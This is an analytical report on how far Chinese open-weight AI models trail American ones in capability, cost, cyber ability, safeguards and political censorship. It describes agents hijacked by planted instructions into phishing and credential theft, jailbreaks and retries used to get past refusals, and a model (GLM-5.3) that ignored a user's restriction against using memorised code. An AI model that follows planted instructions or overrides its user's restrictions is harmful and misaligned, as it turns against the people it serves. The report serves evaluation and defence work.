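People who agree on every score can still disagree about the lag, because scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the American model just below overstates it, and counting from the one just above understates it. Fitting a smooth line to each country's models, which scaling01 prefers and CAISI does, gives an estimate in between.

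The estimated gap can vary by several months depending on which American model is used for comparison. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is therefore more than eight months behind measured from GPT-5's release, and five months behind measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

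Epoch AI runs a version of the second calculation for every day in a period. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag for January to May 2026 was four months under this rule, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The four-month figure is therefore generous to open-weight models. It is also the most recent general estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

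The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index instead of its Intelligence Index, because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change between versions. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a public closed-weight model reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December 2026. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 52 days when the model first became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. All three figures are correct. They differ because a model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it.

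| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | about 8 |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 2.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with its closest American match | about 6, from release dates |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with closed models | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
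| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 3 (2 when the weights came out) |

Epoch AI's seven-month estimate compares Chinese with American models and averages the gap since 2023. Its four-month estimate compares open with closed models over five months of 2026. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry found a similar lag in cyber.

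These estimates don't settle whether the gap is closing. It shrank on yaroslavvb's chart from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months, but Epoch AI's average rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four (early 2026). CAISI can't resolve the disagreement because it has published no general capability results for a Chinese model since GLM-5.2.

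Every estimate in the table also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI says its figure may understate the true gap for this reason. Chinese labs can hold models back too, though Epoch AI is concerned with the leading closed labs. The omission hardly matters to a hospital choosing among released models, but it matters much more to a government that wants to know what its rival's labs can do.

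Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June 2026, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3% in October. These are differences in score, and no fixed rule converts them into time. They also vary by test: V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6% on GPQA-Diamond and by 44% on PortBench. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as tests age and all good models near the top score. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models on a separate set of tests for each generation. On the set from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, but on yaroslavvb's chart the same model has the widest lag, at 9.8 months.

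### Which models are cheaper?

A model that is six months behind may still be the better buy if it costs less. In 2025, CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini, the small version of GPT-5, performed at a similar level to DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35% less on average over 13 benchmarks. But by May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

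For the 2026 comparison, CAISI first looked for a fair opponent. It removed American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini was left. It then added up what each model's tokens cost at the developer's listed prices, and kept only the tasks that both models had solved:

relative cost = V4's average cost on tasks both solved / GPT-5.4 mini's average cost on the same tasks

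A value below 1 means that V4 is cheaper. The price of a token alone can't settle this, because one model may need far more tokens than another to reach the same answer. The two developers also charge differently for different kinds of token:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

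An agent that reads 10 million tokens, of which 1 million are new and the rest cached, and writes 200,000 would cost $2.57 to run with V4 and $2.33 with GPT-5.4 mini. If only 300,000 of the input tokens were new, V4 would cost $1.36 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.85. V4 is more expensive for new input but cheaper for cached input and output, so which model costs less depends on the task.

Counting only the tasks that both models solve prevents a model that gives up early from looking cheap. But it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers still pay for. Each model solved about 32% of the hacking puzzles, so at least two thirds of that benchmark was excluded from the cost comparison. The remaining puzzles are also likely to be the easier ones. CAISI left out all of PortBench because the cost comparison method can't yet handle partial scores, and all of ARC-AGI-2 because of technical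 problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

CAISI doesn't explain the reversal. Both sides had new models and new prices by 2026, and CAISI summarised the results differently, with an average over 13 benchmarks the first time and a count over 7 the second. DeepSeek went from losing this kind of comparison to mostly winning it, but the two results can't be used to measure how much its position improved. The prices are also for DeepSeek's own service. An organisation that hosts the weights itself pays for chips and electricity instead, so it can't use these figures to work out whether V4 would save money.

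Chinese models are not always cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and its output price is nearly three times that of DeepSeek's V4.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported on 20 November that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model eleven days later. According to Raschka, Ergo leads the American open-weight models and is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

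## What do the tests show about cyberattack ability, hijacking and safeguards?

CAISI and UK AISI test hijacking, safeguards and cyberattack ability separately, but the results are easy to mix up because people call all of them "security". Hijacking tests measure whether instructions hidden in an email or document can make an agent act against its user. Safeguard tests measure whether a model will help a user who has bad intentions, and cyber tests measure how useful that help would be. Companies and governments can't judge from a capability rating whether a stranger could take over an AI agent or how much help a model would give a criminal.

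A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits, code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

### Turning an agent against its user

In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away the user's login details. The ratio shows a large difference between models that a company might connect to its email, but a buyer can't work out from it how often an attack succeeds, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% both give a ratio of 12.

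For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private benchmark called HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI plants an attack in this material. CAISI paired each of four tasks the attacker wants done with each of three places to hide the instructions, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly available attacks on a practice set, picked the one that worked best against that model, and measured how often it succeeded in new scenarios. This is tougher than averaging over all 31 attacks, and more realistic, because a real attacker can also test attacks beforehand and keep what works.

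GLM-5.2 resisted all of the public attacks. But developers can read those attacks too, and may train a model to resist them specifically. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American ones. This result is more relevant than the first to a company that expects a determined attacker, but it comes from only one attacker task, one hiding place and five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

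The two evaluations don't show that Chinese models in general became safe from hijacking within a year, because they tested models from different companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and may have used different attacks. The American models were tested with their outer filters on, so a company that hosts GLM-5.2 might narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

An agent can also ignore its user's instructions when no attacker is involved. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly output code it remembered from training after the AI security firm Irregular told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. That seems sensible for a model from any country, because an agent that can't send money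 or delete files does less damage when something goes wrong.

### Helping a malicious user

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and sent them to the model both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. CAISI also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may comply without giving useful information. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so the test is too coarse to rank two fairly careful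 models, though it can easily distinguish a model like R1-0528 from a careful one.

These refusals depend on the user admitting to bad intentions. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each one, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The tasks don't mention a victim, and GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages per task.

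It is hard to say when a model should refuse to write an exploit. Security researchers build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refuses is of little use to them, but one that never refuses will also help criminals who don't mention their purpose. American developers deal with this partly by checking who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Developers of open-weight models can't check the identity of people who have downloaded the weights.

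Other Chinese models behave similarly. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but UK AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. A likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks resembled those in ExploitBench, which involved technical work with no stated malicious intent.

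In biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how detailed the answer was, but not whether it was correct, so a wrong answer counts as much as an equally detailed right one. The test therefore can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who wanted to do harm. The model's 91% score on graduate-level science questions is a reason not to assume that its answers are mostly wrong. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't judge whether the American models were being careful or refusing to explain things that any biology student may need to know.

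### Do safeguards matter if anyone can remove them?

One objection to all of these safeguard scores is that an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals they measure. CAISI accepts this and describes its results as a lower bound, since they cover only misuse through prompts. Whether the original model complied with 94% of malicious requests or 8% doesn't matter to a skilled attacker who is going to remove the refusals anyway.

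The same goes for American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo. All the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 were closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers comparing countries can't use the results to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. A comparison with gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, would have been more informative on that point.

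The objection is much weaker when the person typing the prompts doesn't control the weights. Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot based on GLM-5.2 on its website. Patients can try to jailbreak it but can't edit the model, so the hospital has good reason to care how well it resists jailbreaks. Customers of a company that hosts the model are in the same position. Some people who could download the weights lack the skill or patience to alter them, although modified copies shared online make this less of an obstacle.

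The objection also doesn't apply to hijacking. A company has no reason to remove its own agent's resistance to planted instructions, and a stranger who sends the agent a malicious email can't change the company's copy of the weights. A buyer should take both the hijacking and jailbreak results seriously. A government worried about professional hackers should mostly ignore the refusal rates and look at what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

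### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

In the joint assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The two best American models score 78.0% and 76.5% in a results table on Z.ai's page for its newer model, *GLM-5.3*.

The ExploitBench score gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or gaining the ability to read and change its memory. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. K3 didn't achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The difference is probably not due to chance, because a model that could do it one time in ten would fail all 41 tasks only about 1% of the time.

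UK AISI and CAISI also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and they estimate a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

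With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker who can fail without consequences doesn't need a high success rate. If the true rate is one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack.

In a real network, failed attempts usually have consequences. The simulation has no defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the goal, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access. Many small businesses have systems like that, but the finding doesn't extend to companies in general.

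The joint assessment was fairly reassuring about the gap between K3 and the most advanced American models. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced a model that did far better at building exploits.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement comes from further training. GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%. On its model page, Z.ai describes this cyber ability as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected. Even if the speed surprised Z.ai, the company should have expected some improvement, since it had specifically trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported.

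Tests by outside evaluators also show the jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute, after correcting its settings, found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment of 17 September rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Agreement among the developer, a rival government and a third country makes the size of the improvement hard to dismiss as marketing or politics.

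How GLM-5.3 compares with the best American models depends on the task. Z.ai reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293, more than twice as many.

Tests of whether a model can find flaws in code may partly measure its memory of that code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Researchers found that in roughly 80% of the successful runs, the model had reconstructed code from memory and this had contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily favour Chinese models.

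Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines in a simulated network, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is a generous standard, and the model failed the other ten on every attempt. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

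In the most alarming assessment, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected defenders because of its skill at building exploits. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to an article on an Argentine hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had 410 attempts, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

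Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones, and it graded its own product against a competitor's. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and its president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills within days of Z.ai's announcement.

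Even so, the finding on exploits is consistent with evidence from outside Anthropic. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The setups differ, so the match is approximate, but it would be odd for Z.ai to exaggerate in a way that supports Anthropic's argument for restrictions. The safeguard comparison is less useful because it compares a protected service with a downloadable model. Its general direction is still believable, since Irregular also got no refusals.

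As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the download. Hugging Face later counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. That isn't the number of users, but with so many downloads, a recall would be impossible.

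The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the alarm. He thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because a month is a short time and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a privately run copy of an open model.

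### How much time do defenders get?

UK AISI treats the lag in cyber ability as time for defenders to prepare. For example, participants in Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

To measure the lag, UK AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. Someone with a general technical background could solve the easiest short tasks. Only eight are at the hardest level, which usually requires at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four difficulty levels. In the simulated network tests, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

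| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber rating | Opus 4.6 | 4, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models generally | Cyber capabilities | none named | 6–7 |

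UK AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag covers two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated networks. It trusts the longer figure less because that figure comes from the simulated networks, of which it has fewer. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The lag was 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

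Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of how far open models lag in cyber ability is within UK AISI's range, at the upper end. But UK AISI's figures suggest that open models are catching up, while Epoch AI's newer estimate gives little sign of it. The cyber lag Epoch AI estimates is also longer than the four months it found for general capability in early 2026.

Neither estimate fits every result for GLM-5.3. UK AISI cautioned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of that jump by August, at least in building exploits, which suggests a lag of about four months. On Irregular's multi-stage attacks, the lag looks more like eight months, because closed models began to show similar results in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

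Chinese models don't always lag behind American ones. A security researcher's post, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, describes ten tests based on flaws that the researcher's team had found, including one that allowed the takeover of accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better on the tests than Opus 4.6. The team had never published the flaws, so leaked answers can't explain the result. Ten scenarios from one team are too few to overturn the broader estimates, but they show that a criminal with a particular kind of target might not have to wait for Chinese models to catch up.

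The American scores come from versions that the public can't get, so the lag doesn't show what most criminals can use. They have to choose between a closed model that blocks many requests and an open one that doesn't. If the closed models' safeguards hold up as well as they did in Anthropic's tests, the best model available for an attack may be an open one, even if it is six months behind. The lag matters more to defenders, because it is how long they have to use the better models before attackers have equally capable ones.

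### What defenders gain

Defenders can download the same models and also benefit from the low price. A 100-million-token run in UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise put GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. At such prices, a small software project could afford to check its code regularly. A bank can also run the model on its own machines, without sending a list of its weaknesses to an outside company.

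A filter can also block a defender when help is most needed. The essay *when guardrails go wrong*, also from DeepLearning.AI, cites the breach at Hugging Face, where American models had declined to help but GLM-5.2 had not, as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but it is only one case, and a closed developer could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

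The side that can act faster, attacker or defender, will probably gain more. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Firefox's users hadn't yet received them. A defender with the same model can find a flaw and write a fix just as cheaply, but the fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers.

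Lawfare argues that governments should expect everyone to have their own model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and should put less effort into mandatory guardrails and more into securing their own systems. The Firefox result supports at least the advice about security. If software makers delivered fixes sooner after publishing them, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaws, whichever country's model they had downloaded.

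## Can tests find political bias and hidden behaviour?

CAISI has published two measurements of political bias in Chinese models, in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek and its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Both times, the models' answers contained more Chinese Communist Party (CCP) claims when CAISI asked in Chinese than in English.

Political bias is fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can guess which subjects to ask about. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains some rare phrase, thousands of ordinary tests can miss it.

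### Counting party claims

For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The models answered in their own words. CAISI had drawn up a list of CCP talking points, which it calls narrative flags, and it checked which of them each answer agreed with. The result is a "CCP alignment score":

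score = average over all questions of (flagged claims the answer agrees with / flagged claims for that question)

If a question has four flagged claims and the answer repeats one, that answer scores 25%. If the next answer repeats none, the average is 12.5%. The same average could come from many answers that each contain a little of the party line, or from a few that consist entirely of it.

CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed 5% of these narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. For V3.1, the gap is therefore about fourfold in Chinese but only about twofold in English. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so filters on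 DeepSeek's service can't explain the result.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions and more flags, and added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in the other two languages. Its Chinese score was level with that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because the question set changed, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% don't show that Kimi is twice as biased. The difference between languages is more useful, because a company that tests a model only in English could badly underestimate the bias its Chinese-speaking customers will see.

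The score measures agreement, although CAISI describes it as a measure of censorship. A heavily censored model could do well on this test by refusing to answer or changing the subject, because such responses express no agreement and would score zero under the published definition.

CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no narrative test, so the evidence on political bias in newer models comes from outside researchers.

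### Evasion, refusal and filters

To catch evasions as well, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two.

On 12 topics, DeepSeek's service returned an error message or a blank response. On another 72, about 11% of the total, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with the environment or technology.

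None of 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, showed either problem. But with only 20 topics, all of them would pass about one time in ten even if 11% of ordinary answers lost the topic's key words. The key-word test is also crude, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. The comparison between topics is better evidence, because chance seems unlikely to explain why the courts were affected and the environment was not.

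Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, so they couldn't fully separate the model from the filters around it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) ran R1 both on DeepSeek's website and on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They asked both copies and six other systems 100 questions on China-sensitive topics, and measured how far each system's answers departed from the rest. The copy on DeepSeek's website diverged from the others, but the AWS copy didn't.

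This suggests that much of what people see on DeepSeek's site comes from the way DeepSeek runs the model. But some of the slant seems to come from the weights, since CAISI found party claims in answers from weights that it ran itself. A slant that appears in a minority of answers may not stand out against the normal variation among eight systems. Someone who self-hosts R1 probably avoids the bluntest censorship but still gets some of the slant. Developers can retrain the model, but those who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in tests for *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish government report from the Psychological Defence Agency.

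The best recent comparison of models is Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked 19 models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. They then did the same with 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Each claim came in four different prompts. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact, in per cent:

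| Model | Uncontroversial claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

General caution about politics can't explain V4 Flash's very large drop, because the model wrote nearly all the other posts. But part of the drop may be unrelated to China. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, by 18 points, perhaps because massacres and mass detention are more sensitive subjects than the Olympics. Quelle and colleagues didn't include equally grim facts about the United States or another country, which would have shown how much of each drop is specific to China.

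For Kimi K3, Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Even if the model had written all 55 posts, its rate would have been only about 52%, so the filter can't explain the whole drop.

GLM-5.2 hardly changed, which shows that a Chinese developer can release a model without this kind of censorship. But in the main part of the benchmark, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, and GLM-5.2 complied 76% of the time. Kimi K3 complied 25% of the time, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, 91%. A buyer who wants a model that discusses Tiananmen freely and refuses to spread propaganda has to test for both.

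The slant can also appear in answers about other countries, which a ministry would miss if it tested a model only on questions about China. For *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, the Central European think tank CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities outside China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, and some answers left out the country in question altogether. The effect was stronger in languages other than English.

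### Who decides that a claim is misleading?

CAISI's score depends on which claims it flags, and a single percentage mixes factual errors with contested positions. Denying the killings of 1989 is a factual error no matter who marks the answer. Calling Taiwan part of China takes a side in a dispute over sovereignty, so a marker can fairly call the answer one-sided, but it isn't false in the same way. A third country would learn much more from separate scores for the two kinds of claim, since it may share Beijing's position on one dispute and Washington's on another.

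In July 2025, Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in English and Chinese and scoring how closely the answers followed Beijing's talking points. A State Department official said that the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. Because the American government had this purpose beyond measurement, readers have good reason to want to see the list of flagged claims.

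According to China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025), Chinese developers often report scores on two Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, which reflect a consensus on what a model must know to discuss China's political system in the way China considers correct. C-Eval's creators argue that English-language benchmarks favour knowledge of the regions that produce them. Their argument is reasonable for general knowledge, but it doesn't justify a model's refusal to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989.

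CAISI's test also counts only CCP claims, so an American model with a strong pro-American slant could get an excellent score. American systems have drawn complaints too. Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite media reports that xAI's Grok avoided or reframed material about misinformation from people linked to its developer, and that Meta's chatbot refused politically sensitive questions.

Their method measures only how far a model's answers differ from those of the others, not whether the answers are true. The six other systems all came from companies outside China, and their typical answers defined what counted as normal. A model could diverge by being the only one to get something right.

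The choice of scoring model can also affect the results. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and found significant differences between the two models. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, did much of the scoring and might have scored o3-mini-high too leniently. Human annotators also took part, which reduces this concern, but a scoring model from a third company would have been a better choice.

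The evidence for censorship is strong despite all this. The studies used different questions, languages and scoring methods, and the most telling results don't depend on anyone's opinion of Chinese policy. If a model discusses a topic in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, or writes 96% of one set of posts but only 18% of another, readers can see that something is suppressing the answers without taking a position on Taiwan's status. Accepting the claim that a model is four times as misleading requires much more trust in the people who wrote the flags.

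### Code written under political prompts

Political training can also affect non-political work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, adding an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. It tried 121 variations, including "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" and "run by Uyghurs". It tested each combination of task and detail five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the full downloaded model, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results.

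When the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open-weight model on the same test, so R1's code was about as safe under those conditions. R1's share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, the gap is a little over two standard errors, and about three of the 121 variations would differ by that much by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Beijing considers all of these subjects sensitive, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

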